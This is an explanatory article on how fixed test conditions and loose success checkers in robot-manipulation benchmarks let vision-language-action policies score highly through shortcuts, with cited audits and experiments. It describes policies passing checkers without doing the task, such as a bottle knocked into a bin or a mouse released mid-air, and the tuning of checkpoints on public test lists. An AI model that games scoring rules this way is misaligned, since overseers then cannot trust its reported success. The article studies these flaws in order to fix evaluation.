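# Static versus randomised scoring in robot benchmarks: why fixed test conditions let policies pass through shortcuts

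## What do static and randomised scoring mean for a robot policy?

A robot manipulation benchmark is a standard set of tasks, usually in simulation, on which researchers measure how often a robot arm successfully carries out an instruction. The benchmark tests the policy, which is the program (almost always a neural network) that turns camera images, the robot's joint and gripper readings and an instruction into movements. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are networks first trained on images and text, then trained further to output robot actions. One attempt at a task is called a rollout, or episode, and runs from a starting state until the robot succeeds or time runs out.

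The test condition for a rollout consists of the object positions, the arm's starting pose, the camera position, the lighting, the appearance of the surfaces, and the wording of the instruction. Static scoring runs every policy on the same fixed and usually public list of test conditions. Randomised scoring samples the conditions from a stated range, so a score of 95% can mean something quite different from the same score under static scoring.

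### One task, from instruction to score

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 simulated tasks for studying lifelong learning, which means learning new tasks without forgetting earlier ones. VLA researchers have since adopted it as a general test of manipulation. One task has the instruction "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". A short text file lists the objects on a kitchen table (a cabinet, a black bowl and a plate) and the small patch of table where each may start. The bowl's patch is a five-centimetre square, and the cabinet's is a two-centimetre square. Each object's angle is fixed.

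For every task, people used a hand controller to steer the simulated arm through the job 50 times while the software recorded images, robot readings and actions. The policy learns to imitate these demonstrations through behavioural cloning. At each recorded step, the network receives the task and the observations so far and proposes an action. Training then adjusts the network to bring that action closer to the one the human operator took. Because this procedure compares only actions, it does not account for whether the bowl ended up in the drawer or which cue led the network to the right movement.

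The test starts from a stored initial state. LIBERO's generator drew starting layouts from the permitted patches once, and everyone who runs the benchmark loads the same file of layouts. The simulator renders the camera images, the policy returns an action, the simulator advances the physics by one step, and the loop repeats. Meanwhile, the success checker, a rule that reads the simulator's state, tests whether the top drawer is open and the bowl is inside it. The rollout ends and counts as a success as soon as both conditions are true, whatever path the arm took. Otherwise it runs to a step limit (600 steps in Liu and colleagues' own experiments) and counts as a failure.

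Papers usually report LIBERO results on suites of ten tasks, with 50 rollouts per task. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) followed this protocol in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, an audit of five widely used benchmarks. Liu and colleagues ran 20 rollouts per task, and 50 became the convention later. A robot that succeeds in 47 of 50 rollouts scores 94% on that task, and the suite score is the mean of the ten task scores. This mean equals the success rate over all 500 rollouts, so a single rollout changes the suite score by 0.2 percentage points.

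LIBERO's test conditions are very close to its training conditions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a modified version of the benchmark, points out that a LIBERO test task has the same instruction, scene, objects and goal as its training task, and differs only in small shifts of the starting positions. The paper describes those shifts as too subtle to see, which is a slight overstatement because a bowl can move five centimetres, but the rest of its description is correct.

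### Five benchmarks and what each one varies

The five benchmarks in Jiang and colleagues' audit are the ones that appear most often in recent work on VLAs, and they differ considerably in what they hold fixed. Within a task, LIBERO keeps the instruction, objects, scenery and camera constant and varies only where the objects sit inside the small patches.

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) puts one robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a button, a switch and three coloured blocks. The desk has four versions, A to D, which differ in surface texture and in the positions of the door, drawer, button and switch. The desk, robot and main camera are in the same place in all four. The policy receives five instructions in a row, in wordings that don't appear in the training data, and its score is the average number of tasks it completes out of five. In the most common version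 of the test, policies train on A, B and C and are tested on D. Jiang and colleagues found that the official test on D starts the blocks in the same fixed poses, although in training they can start anywhere in a range.

SimplerEnv simulates two real laboratory setups, one with a Google robot and one with a small arm called the WidowX. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced it to test policies in simulation after they have been trained on real robot data, the reverse of the usual order. The WidowX test has four tasks, each with a fixed grid of 24 starting states, and uses a single fixed camera.

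RoboCasa is a set of household tasks in computer-generated kitchens with varied layouts, styles and objects. However, the test protocol that Jiang and colleagues followed uses only five fixed pairings of layout and style for its 24 tasks and does not vary the camera or textures.

RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 tasks for a pair of robot arms and two kinds of test. The clean test has a plain, fixed background, a fixed table height and no distracting objects. The randomised test varies the background, table height and lighting, and scatters distracting objects on the table.

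Benchmarks are seldom entirely static or randomised. Even in LIBERO, the positions of the bowls vary, and RoboCasa uses generated kitchens but tests on five fixed combinations of layout and style.

### The two scores

Write $\pi$ for the policy and $c$ for a test condition. Let $Y(\pi, c)$ be the outcome of one rollout of $\pi$ from $c$: 1 if the success checker finds the goal satisfied at some step before the time limit, and 0 if it never does. (For CALVIN, $Y$ is instead the number of tasks completed, from 0 to 5.) The static score is the mean outcome over a fixed list:

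$$S_{\text{static}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y(\pi, c_i)$$

Here $c_1, \dots, c_N$ are the $N$ conditions on the list, one for each rollout. For a LIBERO suite, $N$ is 500.

The randomised score is an expectation, the success rate that a policy would show over endlessly many conditions from a stated range:

$$S_{\text{rand}}(\pi; D) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\big[Y(\pi, c)\big] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} Y(\pi, c'_j)$$

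$D$ is the distribution of conditions, meaning their range and how often each part of it comes up. $\mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}$ is the average over conditions drawn from $D$. The evaluator can only run finitely many rollouts, so they draw $M$ conditions $c'_1, \dots, c'_M$ independently from $D$ and take the mean over those, which differs from the true value by some sampling error.

The right-hand side of the second formula looks just like the first, but the two scores can differ, as an invented example shows. Suppose a policy picks up a bowl if it lies within 10 centimetres of the middle of the table and fails otherwise. On a fixed list whose bowls all lie within 5 centimetres of the middle, it scores 100%. If the evaluator instead draws the position uniformly at random from a strip that extends 20 centimetres to either side of the middle, its expected score is 50%. If the strip extends only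 5 centimetres to either side, the expected score is 100% again, although this is still a randomised score under the formula.

LIBERO defines a task as a distribution of initial states plus a goal, and the policy's objective as an expectation over that distribution. This definition implies a randomised score, but the score is static in practice because the starting states come from a stored file.

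### Three choices inside the word "randomised"

When people call a benchmark randomised, they may mean that it covers a wide range of conditions, that it draws new conditions for every evaluation, or that outsiders cannot see the conditions beforehand. A benchmark can have any one of these properties without the others.

How widely the test conditions vary determines what a policy must handle. If the camera never moves in the test, success doesn't show that the policy can handle a moved camera, no matter how often the evaluator randomises the bowl's position.

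Redrawing the starting states for each evaluation helps in a narrower way, by removing the advantage of fitting a policy to the 500 particular states in a file. But if the new states come from the same small patches, a policy that has learned those patches will score just as well.

A public list of test conditions lets developers run the official test as often as they like and keep whichever version scores best. LIBERO has no separate validation set for such trial runs, so its test suites serve both purposes. To measure the effect of this selection, Jiang and colleagues trained a small network on each of LIBERO's four usual suites, saved several versions during training and scored them all on the test. The best version beat the last one by between 0.6 and 4.4 percentage points. Keeping the list secret would make this kind of selection much harder, and the scoring would still be static. Maintainers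 could also publish the generator and its range and withhold only the seed, the number that determines the generator's random draws. Developers could then practise on the range without seeing the exact test conditions.

The most confusing case is the frozen sample, where someone draws a set of conditions at random once and then reuses it unchanged for every policy. The scoring is static even though the conditions were drawn at random. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a large example. It alters 40 LIBERO tasks in seven ways: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background textures and image noise. The ranges are far wider than LIBERO's. For example, the camera can be up to twice as far from the scene as in the original. A program generated 500 variants of each of the four suites for each kind of change, 14,000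 in total, and the published test contains 10,030 of them.

LIBERO-Plus tests every policy on the same 10,030 variants, so its scores are static by the first formula. The list is harder to fit than a list of 24 starting states because it is longer, and a policy has to handle more because it covers a wider range of conditions. But the variants are not drawn afresh for each test, so a developer can still tune a policy against them.

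The list was also selected for difficulty. Fei and colleagues ran several existing models on the 14,000 candidate conditions, removed those that all or most of the models solved, and balanced the rest across the kinds of change. This keeps the test from being too easy, but the average over the remaining 10,030 no longer estimates expected success over everything the generator can produce, because the selection favours conditions on which those particular models failed. A policy with similar weaknesses would probably score lower on the published list than on the full range, while one with different weaknesses might well score higher.

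### Why researchers adopted fixed tests

Fixed lists of test conditions helped with a real problem. When Mees and colleagues wrote, methods for teaching robots to follow instructions were hard to compare because there were no standard benchmarks or shared code. Their baseline was among the best methods of its time, but it had no public implementation, so they had to write their own. A common list of conditions removes one large source of doubt, because neither policy gets easier starting conditions when both start from the same 500 states.

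Static scoring also lets researchers compare a new result with an old one without rerunning the old policy, which is often impossible. Jiang and colleagues needed both the trained weights and the evaluation script to reproduce a policy's reported score, and for most policies they could not get both.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* gives the expense and inefficiency of testing on physical robots as the reason for building SimplerEnv. Most of the saving over physical tests comes from the simulator and would remain if the test conditions were randomised, but a short list of fixed conditions saves further time and money. LIBERO's four usual suites take 2,000 rollouts, while LIBERO-Plus takes about five times as many at one rollout per variant.

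Debugging is perhaps the least controversial use of static scoring. An engineer whose policy drops the bowl from starting state 17 can change something and try state 17 again, though two runs from the same state can diverge if the hardware changes. Jiang and colleagues, who otherwise criticise these benchmarks, consider them good for quick iteration, debugging and comparison with one's own earlier runs.

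LIBERO is now used well beyond that role. Jiang and colleagues counted 79 papers first posted to the preprint server arXiv in March 2026 alone that gave at least one numerical result on LIBERO. Their search left out some indexes, so the true figure may be higher. Their running total by late May was 551. Zhou and colleagues call LIBERO the de facto standard for reporting results on VLAs. With so many papers using it, a weakness in its scoring affects how the field judges its progress.

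### Shortcuts, and how much a high score proves

A shortcut is a way to earn a score without the ability that the score is supposed to show. In the drawer task, the bowl always starts inside the same five-centimetre square. A policy might look for the bowl and reach for it, or it might make roughly the same reaching movement every time and rely on the gripper being wide enough to cover the variation in the bowl's position. If both methods end with the bowl in the open drawer, the success checker returns the same result for both.

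Whether something counts as a shortcut depends on what people claim the score shows. A memorised reach is a good solution for a robot in a factory cell where the bowl always stands in the same square. It becomes a shortcut when readers take the score as evidence that the robot can find bowls. According to Jiang and colleagues, a high score on LIBERO is meant to require understanding the instruction, and people also read it as a sign of broad generalisation because large VLAs hold the top places.

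The existence of a shortcut doesn't show how many high-scoring policies lack the ability being tested, because that depends partly on how often the shortcut works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of all policies have the ability and 90% of those reach a high score. If only 5% of the policies without the ability reach it, about 89% of high scorers have the ability, and the score is strong evidence. If a shortcut lets 90% of the policies without the ability reach the high score, the share of high scorers with the ability falls to 30%, the same as among all policies. If the shortcut lets only 45% of them through, the share is about 46%.

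It does not fall below the initial 30% in any of these cases. If a policy can get a high score through a shortcut, the score is no evidence of ability, and we are left with whatever we had reason to believe beforehand. But the shortcut is no reason to conclude that a high-scoring policy lacks the ability. Jiang and colleagues, whose own small network came close to the best published LIBERO scores, are careful not to draw that conclusion. They compare the benchmark to a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answer key. Passing such a test is no evidence that someone can drive, though many people who pass it drive well.

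## How can a policy score highly in fixed scenes without the skill being tested?

A policy that learns by imitation may not learn to look for the named object if a simpler cue already predicts the right movement. LIBERO usually provides such a cue because its test repeats the training tasks almost exactly. For the task "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", a network can link that sentence, or that arrangement of objects, to one reaching movement without identifying the bottle of dressing.

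### Two policies that fit the same demonstrations

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, describe this situation with conditional entropy, which measures how much uncertainty about one thing remains once we know another. For a task $T$ and a cue $x$, it is

$$H(T \mid x) = -\sum_{x,\,T} p(x, T)\,\log_2 p(T \mid x)$$

If a suite has ten equally common tasks and we have no cue at all, the uncertainty is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. If the cue always settles which task it is, the uncertainty is zero. For LIBERO's training data, Chen and colleagues give

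$$H(T \mid \ell) \approx 0, \qquad H(T \mid s) \approx 0$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction and $s$ is the observation, meaning the camera images and robot readings. Either one usually identifies the task without the other. LIBERO-Goal is an exception, because its ten tasks share a single scene. At the start of a Goal rollout the scene leaves nearly all of the 3.3 bits open, and only the instruction can settle them.

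In LIBERO, the objects' positions barely change between demonstrations of a task, so the arm usually makes similar movements in each one. A cue that identifies the task therefore also identifies roughly what the arm should do. Identifying the task would not be enough if the same task required quite different movements on different occasions.

Chen and colleagues contrast two idealised policies. The grounded policy works out what the instruction refers to and finds it in the scene:

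$$\pi_{\text{ground}}(a \mid s, \ell) = \pi\big(a \mid g(s, r(\ell))\big)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $r(\ell)$ is the thing that the instruction refers to, and $g$ locates that thing in the observation. If someone moves the bottle, $g$ returns a new location and the action changes. The lookup policy instead picks a familiar behaviour from the instruction:

$$\pi_{\text{lookup}}(a \mid s, \ell) = \pi\big(a \mid k(\ell)\big), \qquad k(\ell) = \arg\min_j \, d\big(f(\ell), f(\ell_j)\big)$$

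The function $f$ turns an instruction into a list of numbers, $d$ measures the distance between two such lists, and $k(\ell)$ is the training instruction closest to the current one. The policy performs the movements that went with that training instruction. The observation $s$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so moving the bottle does not change the policy's movements.

On the demonstrations these two policies act almost identically, and since imitation training compares only actions, they have almost the same loss. Chen and colleagues work this out for flow matching, the training method of the two VLAs they study, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T-N1.7 from Nvidia. A flow-matching network learns to turn random noise into an action. Each training step takes a demonstrated action $a$ and a noise sample $a_0$, and mixes them into $a_t = (1-t)a_0 + ta$ for some $t$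 between 0 and 1. The network then has to predict $a - a_0$, the direction from the noise to the action. Under a squared-error loss, the best possible prediction is the average direction given all of the network's inputs:

$$v^*(a_t, t \mid s, \ell) = \mathbb{E}\big[a - a_0 \mid a_t, t, s, \ell\big]$$

If $k(\ell)$ nearly determines the demonstrated action, this average hardly changes when we replace $s$ and $\ell$ with $k(\ell)$:

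$$\mathbb{E}\big[a - a_0 \mid a_t, t, s, \ell\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[a - a_0 \mid a_t, t, k(\ell)\big]$$

A network that uses only the instruction key can therefore get close to the lowest loss that any network could reach.

The objects shift by a few centimetres, so a policy that watches the object and corrects its reach will match the demonstrations slightly better than one that never looks. Training therefore favours some use of the cameras, if only for small corrections. The argument also doesn't predict that training will produce a lookup from instruction to movement. It shows that the demonstrations aren't enough to distinguish the two policies, and that more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help. The data would need scenes in which the same instruction calls for a different movement.

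### A probe that cannot read the instruction

Jiang and colleagues tested the argument directly with a deliberately small policy they call a probe. It has about 90 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA, a widely cited open VLA. The probe consists of DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder, and a small network that outputs actions. It had no pretraining on large robot datasets and has no language encoder. Instead of the instruction, it receives a task number, which it uses to look up a list of numbers learned for that task. These lists start out random, so they contain no information about what any word means.

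The table compares the probe's scores with those of the most-cited large VLA that has a comparable result, and with the best published result. Jiang and colleagues excluded policies that were further trained with reinforcement learning, because the probe learned only by imitation. CALVIN scores are out of five, and the letters stand for the desks used in training and testing.

| Test | Probe | Most-cited comparable VLA | Best reported |
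|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 100.0% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | 53.7% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, D to D | 3.12 | 2.83 | 4.52 |
| CALVIN, ABC to D | 3.24 | 2.48 | 4.78 |
| CALVIN, ABCD to D | 3.87 | 4.09 | 4.80 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 0.0% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean | 60.4% | 72.8% | 95.8% |
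| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised | 59.4% | 72.8% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 49.6% | 79.2% |

The probe comes within one percentage point of the best published result on three of the four LIBERO suites and falls 6.4 points short on LIBERO-Long. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Jiang and colleagues picked the small network's best saved versions by their test scores and tuned it separately for each suite. The versions from the end of training scored 98.2%, 99.4%, 94.8% and 88.0%, which lowers the mean from 97.6% to 95.1%. These lower figures are better for judging small networks in general. But one policy that passes without reading is enough for the argument about the benchmark, and even 95.1% is far above OpenVLA's mean of 76.5%.

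The LIBERO result shows that a small model can score highly there without large-scale robot pretraining or any understanding of sentences. It doesn't show that a policy could pass without seeing. The probe receives images from a table-facing camera and a wrist camera, along with the robot's own readings, and it may well find the objects within their small patches. It looks up the task as $\pi_{\text{lookup}}$ does, but it can use the cameras to carry the task out. A high LIBERO score could therefore still be decent evidence of visual control over a few centimetres.

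The task number helps the probe more on CALVIN, where different wordings of the same subtask share one of 34 numbers. CALVIN tests policies on wordings that were not in the training data, so the number gives the probe information that other policies have to infer from unfamiliar text. The CALVIN scores therefore show how well a small network performs when it is given the identity of the subtask. It beats the comparison VLA under two of the three protocols but scores well below the best.

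### What the low scores mean

The probe scores low on RoboCasa, RoboTwin 2.0 and SimplerEnv, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that these benchmarks lack the shortcut. They do lack one that this particular probe can use, but the probe fails for different reasons, most of which have little to do with language.

Each RoboCasa probe was trained on a single task, so it always attempted the right one. The probes still succeeded in only 226 of 1,200 rollouts. They probably failed because, after 50 demonstrations, they could not see or move well enough to handle unfamiliar objects in varied kitchens. A policy that scores 79% must have that visual and motor skill, but the comparison doesn't show whether it also uses the instruction.

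In RoboTwin 2.0, the probe also received the task number. Its results varied widely by task. In the clean test, it succeeded every time at shaking a bottle but only 6% of the time at moving a stapler onto a pad. Its average success rate was only one percentage point lower in randomised scenes than in clean ones, which makes sense because its training data included 500 demonstrations per task in randomised scenes. Varied backgrounds and clutter therefore did not in themselves stop the probe, at least when it had been trained on them.

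The probe scored zero on SimplerEnv, but this result does not test task lookup. The usual training data for the benchmark's WidowX tasks come from a real robot, and the instructions are too varied to give each one a number, so Jiang and colleagues had the probe read them through a pretrained text encoder. They later trained even smaller networks, one per task, on demonstrations recorded in the simulator from starting states very close to the official ones, and these networks succeeded in 91 of 96 rollouts. The probe's failure therefore reflects the distance between the training data and the test more than any protection against shortcuts.

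### Which cues large policies use

Jiang and colleagues designed their probe around a lookup, so its success does not show how the large VLAs get their scores. Other researchers have removed or altered parts of the input to VLAs that do well on LIBERO. A policy that still succeeds without an input did not need that input. Failure is harder to interpret, because the policy may have needed the missing information, or the blank may have been unlike anything in its training data.

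A policy can identify the task from the look of the scene alone. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more precise version of OpenVLA, an empty instruction. Its success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed, so it didn't need the instruction there. Zhou and colleagues found a similar result when they replaced an instruction with random letters.

However, the results on the other suites fit the entropy argument less well. In LIBERO-Goal, a policy without an instruction should be unable to tell which of the ten tasks to do, so its score should collapse. Yet Fei and colleagues report a marked drop only on LIBERO-Long, which they attribute to long tasks depending more on the instruction. They do not explain the Goal result. Small differences between the starting states might reveal the task, but that is a guess. For now, the blank-instruction test is good evidence of a scene shortcut on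 LIBERO-Object, but its results elsewhere are puzzling.

The wording of the instruction can also work as a cue, as $k(\ell)$ describes. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 on altered versions of the LIBERO-Goal tasks. In one group of 30 rollouts, where they changed several parts of the task at once, the policy never did what the new instruction required, and 21 times it carried out some other task from its training data. If it had ignored language, it would have kept doing the original task, so the new words were triggering a familiar but wrong behaviour.

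They also found signs of this choice in the network's internal state. For 45 such rollouts, they compared the state produced by the altered instruction with the states produced by the ten training instructions in the same scene. In 34 cases, the closest state belonged to the task the policy actually carried out. Comparing the words alone identified that task in only 22 cases, so shared vocabulary does not fully explain the match.

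Chen and colleagues then tested whether these states influence the arm by replacing them, in the LIBERO-Object suite, with states computed for a different task. The arm ended up nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of the 200 control rollouts, but it never completed the other task. The replacement states also carried visual information about the other task's scene, so the experiment shows that the states influence the arm, but not that the words alone do.

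The most striking behaviour comes from using object position as a cue. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from the scene, the policy still reached for the place where the bottle usually stands and closed its gripper on nothing. When they replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, it picked up the soup. Both examples come from a single task and are reported without counts. They are also weaker evidence against the policy than they seem, because LIBERO's demonstrations never show what to do when an object is missing, so the policy had no right action to imitate. The behaviour shows that the policy doesn't check for the object before reaching, but not what it would do if the dressing were visible somewhere else.

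Chen and colleagues tested that case with π0.5 by swapping the positions of objects without changing the instruction. In 25 of 30 rollouts, the policy repeated its original behaviour and went to the wrong object. But when they moved the correct object 10 centimetres without swapping it, the policy followed it successfully in 25 of 30 rollouts. They then combined the changes, putting a different object in the usual place and shifting it 10 centimetres. In all nine rollouts, the policy reached for the wrong object at its new position.

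This rules out the simplest form of memorisation, in which the arm replays a fixed path to fixed coordinates. π0.5 seems to choose its target by rough location and then use the cameras to reach it accurately, as one would expect if training rewards using vision to correct the arm's movement but not to choose the target. Fei and colleagues also infer that policies rely on position, because several coped with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target was moved.

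A policy can also repeat a habitual movement that no longer fits the task. Chen and colleagues had a person watch 381 rollouts of π0.5 under a range of altered scenes and instructions and label what the policy did. It carried out the original task in 52% of rollouts and another task from training in 15%. In a few more, it combined pieces of different tasks, bringing the total for familiar behaviour to 69%. It did what the new conditions required, or nearly so, in 27%, and failed without any coherent movement in 4%. GR00T-N1.7 showed familiar behaviour in 73% of the same tests and met the new requirement in 14%.

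A second person independently labelled 117 of the π0.5 rollouts and agreed on whether the behaviour was familiar in about 91% of them, so the labels seem fairly reliable. But the percentages depend heavily on which changes the set includes. The share of familiar behaviour rises from 69% to 87% when two kinds of change are left out because the familiar movement can still be correct for them. None of these figures estimates how often the policies would go wrong in ordinary use.

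When Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with a black frame, success fell almost to zero. This doesn't support the idea that the policies can pass by repeating a habitual movement without camera input. It doesn't prove that they need to see the target either, because a black frame is itself very unfamiliar to them. When the researchers blacked out only the third-person camera and left the wrist camera on, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts. In those rollouts, the policies needed no overall view of the scene. They may make a familiar reach and correct it once the object comes into the wrist camera's view, although the wrist camera may also show enough of the table to identify the task.

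These results are good evidence that large VLAs use shortcuts in practice, although they come from only a handful of policies fine-tuned on LIBERO. They also show that a policy can respond to both the words and the images and still choose the wrong action, which the probe could not show.

### How training data create the cues

LIBERO's demonstrations are few and tidy, but the broader robot data used to train VLAs may encourage shortcuts too. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that this is true of Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of such data, which contains over a million episodes recorded separately by different groups. They examined 27 of its sub-datasets and found that each has little variety in images and instructions compared with ordinary vision datasets. The sub-datasets also barely overlap in appearance, so a camera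 view can reveal which one an episode came from and therefore which tasks are likely.

Xing and colleagues saw apparent consequences in SimplerEnv. Three policies trained on the collection were told to "put the spoon on the towel", an instruction from one sub-dataset, but all three tried to pick up a coke can, a task found only in another. The researchers acknowledge that they did not identify which cue was responsible. It could be the background, the camera angle or something else.

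A test on a real robot arm isolated the effect of camera position. Researchers fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position and its own instruction. When they gave the second instruction with the camera in the first position, the policy carried out the first instruction. It had learned to link the action to the camera position instead of the instruction.

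Xing and colleagues model this with two variables: $u$ for what matters to the task, such as the object and instruction, and $v$ for what doesn't, such as the viewpoint. They measure how closely the two are tied by normalised mutual information, $\overline{I}(u,v)$, which is 0 if the variables are independent and 1 if each fully determines the other. Suppose that a dataset has two halves of equal size which share no values of $u$ or $v$, and that the variables are independent within each half. Then

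$$\overline{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}, \qquad C = H(u_1) + H(u_2) + H(v_1) + H(v_2)$$

where $C$ adds up the variety within the two halves, in bits. If each half has one object position and one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and $\overline{I}$ is 1, so the viewpoint settles everything. If each half has four equally common positions and four equally common viewpoints, each entropy is 2 bits, $C$ is 8 and $\overline{I}$ falls to one third.

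Because $\overline{I}$ is a proportion, it can fall even though the cue remains. In both examples, you can still tell with certainty from the viewpoint which half of the data you are in, which is worth exactly one bit. The added variety leaves more to work out after that, so the viewpoint alone no longer determines the movement. Removing the cue itself requires the halves to overlap. Xing and colleagues also derive an upper limit on $\overline{I}$ that shrinks as the halves share more values and reaches zero when they share all of them.

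Results on a real robot were consistent with this. Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both camera positions. The score for shortcut behaviour, which a person assigned by watching the robot, fell from 0.6 to 0, and the success rate on unfamiliar pairings of camera and instruction rose from 20% to 75%. The new demonstrations showed the policy that camera position doesn't always determine the task, but did not include those pairings. When the researchers instead generated artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint, the shortcut score fell to 0.15 and success rose to 55%. The experiment was small, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures.

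In LIBERO-Spatial, Xing and colleagues varied the conditions more systematically. They trained π0, a smaller VLA called MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which takes no language input, on two groups of demonstrations. Each group had its own range of viewpoints and its own set of object positions, and the tests paired positions from one group with viewpoints from the other. When there was little variety within the groups and a large gap between them, the policies relied on the viewpoint and never succeeded. Widening the range of viewpoints or narrowing the gap between the groups weakened the shortcut in all three policies. Adding more object positions helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, probably because it had no instruction identifying the relevant object.

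More variety can also lower success. In a further experiment, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints in MiniVLA's training data from two to ten, but gave each task its own viewpoint. The viewpoint now identified the exact task rather than just the group, and success on the unfamiliar pairings fell to zero.

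## How can a policy satisfy the scoring rule without doing the task?

Changing the scene can expose a policy that relies on a familiar reaching motion, but only if the success checker scores the new rollouts correctly. Each task has its own checker, which takes a few values from the simulator, such as object positions, contacts between bodies and how far the gripper is open, and compares them with thresholds. If those comparisons don't match the instruction, a policy can score without doing the task, even in a scene it has never encountered.

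### What a checker measures

In one RoboTwin 2.0 task, the robot must place an object on a stand. The checker returns success if the object is within 3 centimetres of the stand horizontally and both grippers have received the command to open. It doesn't test the object's height or its contact with the stand. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the simulated robot hold a computer mouse 21 centimetres above the stand and then sent the open command. The checker returned success on the next physics step, with the mouse still between the robot's fingers.

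This is a false acceptance, meaning the checker passes a rollout that did not follow the instruction. The opposite error is a false rejection. In another RoboTwin task, the instruction is to pick up two bottles, one with each arm, but the checker also requires the bottles to end up at the centre of the table. A robot that lifts both bottles somewhere else fails even though it followed the instruction.

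As before, $Y$ is the checker's verdict on a rollout. Let $Z$ be 1 if a person who reads the instruction and watches the rollout would call it a success, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathbb{E}[Z] + P(Y=1, Z=0) - P(Y=0, Z=1)$$

The expected score is the true success rate, plus the rate of false acceptances, minus the rate of false rejections. The two errors can cancel, so a score may be about right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Both error rates depend on the policy, so a flaw in the checker distorts a comparison when one policy triggers it more often than another.

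### Faster approximations that beat the original

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, came across such flaws while studying ways to make VLAs run faster. Their policy, π0.5, turns noise into an action over several steps. One method, DP-Cache, recomputes only some of those steps and reuses stored results for the rest. Another, ProbeFlow, takes fewer steps when the path from noise to action is nearly straight. These methods made the policy 1.5 to 2.6 times as fast. They only approximate the original policy and add no new ability, yet the faster versions scored higher on some tasks.

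To find out why, the researchers compared rollouts of the original and accelerated policies from the same starting scene. They plotted the paths of the object and gripper against the region the checker accepts, and watched videos only where the plot looked suspicious. When they found a flaw, they looked for the same kind in other tasks and benchmarks. They covered seven benchmarks: LIBERO, its variants LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, RoboTwin, RoboCasa, VLABench (which tests reasoning over longer tasks) and RoboDojo (which has simulated and real-robot tests).

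The audit found 22 bugs, where the code departs from the intended task or test procedure. Nine are mismatches between instructions, demonstrations and checkers, and the others involve faulty starting conditions and uncontrolled randomness. It also found four design limitations, where the code works as written but the test misses something important. These are incomplete success criteria, arbitrary thresholds, unrealistic object masses, and smoothing of the robot's movements that hides jerky commands.

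The table gives success rates in percent before and after four of the corrections. DP-Cache-Fast reuses more stored results than DP-Cache-Slow.

| RoboTwin task and correction | Original policy | DP-Cache-Fast | DP-Cache-Slow | ProbeFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put Bottles Dustbin: require delivery by the gripper | 24 → 24 | 26 → 22 | 28 → 22 | 28 → 22 |
| Place Shoe: accept either orientation | 65 → 74 | 68 → 69 | 66 → 67 | 68 → 69 |
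| Rotate QRCode: drop unstated height and release rules | 56 → 66 | 60 → 62 | 48 → 57 | 59 → 60 |
| Place Fan: raise the fan's mass from 10 g to 600 g | 40 → 38 | 61 → 33 | 51 → 38 | 59 → 34 |

In Put Bottles Dustbin, the instruction tells the robot to pick up a bottle and drop it into the bin. In one rollout, the DP-Cache-Slow policy knocked the bottle off the table without ever grasping it, and the bottle rolled into the region that the checker tests. The original checker counted this as a success because it tests only where the bottle ends up. The stricter check also requires the gripper to have held the bottle above that region shortly before it fell in. Under this check, DP-Cache-Slow's success rate drops from 28% to 22%, so about a fifth of its successes had not met the new requirement. The original policy stays at 24%.

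Place Shoe has the opposite problem. The instruction is to put a shoe on a mat, but the checker also requires the toe to point left, as it does in the scripted demonstrations. The original policy often put the shoe down facing right and failed. Once the checker accepted both orientations, its success rate rose from 65% to 74%, while DP-Cache-Fast gained only one point. The original score therefore rewards copying the demonstrations as well as following the instruction, and a reader who sees only the instruction would not know this. The orientation is arguably not entirely unstated, since the policy learns the task partly from the demonstrations.

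The reversals are weaker evidence than the individual cases. If each score came from 100 rollouts, a four-point gap between two policies could easily be chance. Chen, Zhou and colleagues also began with tasks where the accelerated policies had done surprisingly well, so they were more likely to find flaws that favoured those policies. But a bottle rolling off the table is clearly not a successful pick-up, and no significance test is needed to establish that. Several of the researchers had also worked on DP-Cache, so they were questioning gains reported for their own method.

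### How common the errors are

Song and colleagues searched more systematically, covering 142 tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, RoboDojo and RoboCasa365, a larger successor to RoboCasa. They gave a language model the instruction and the checker's code, and asked it to describe separately what each required. The model then proposed up to four situations in which the two might disagree and wrote programs to create them in the simulator. A second model, which did not see the code, judged from pictures of the results whether the checker was wrong.

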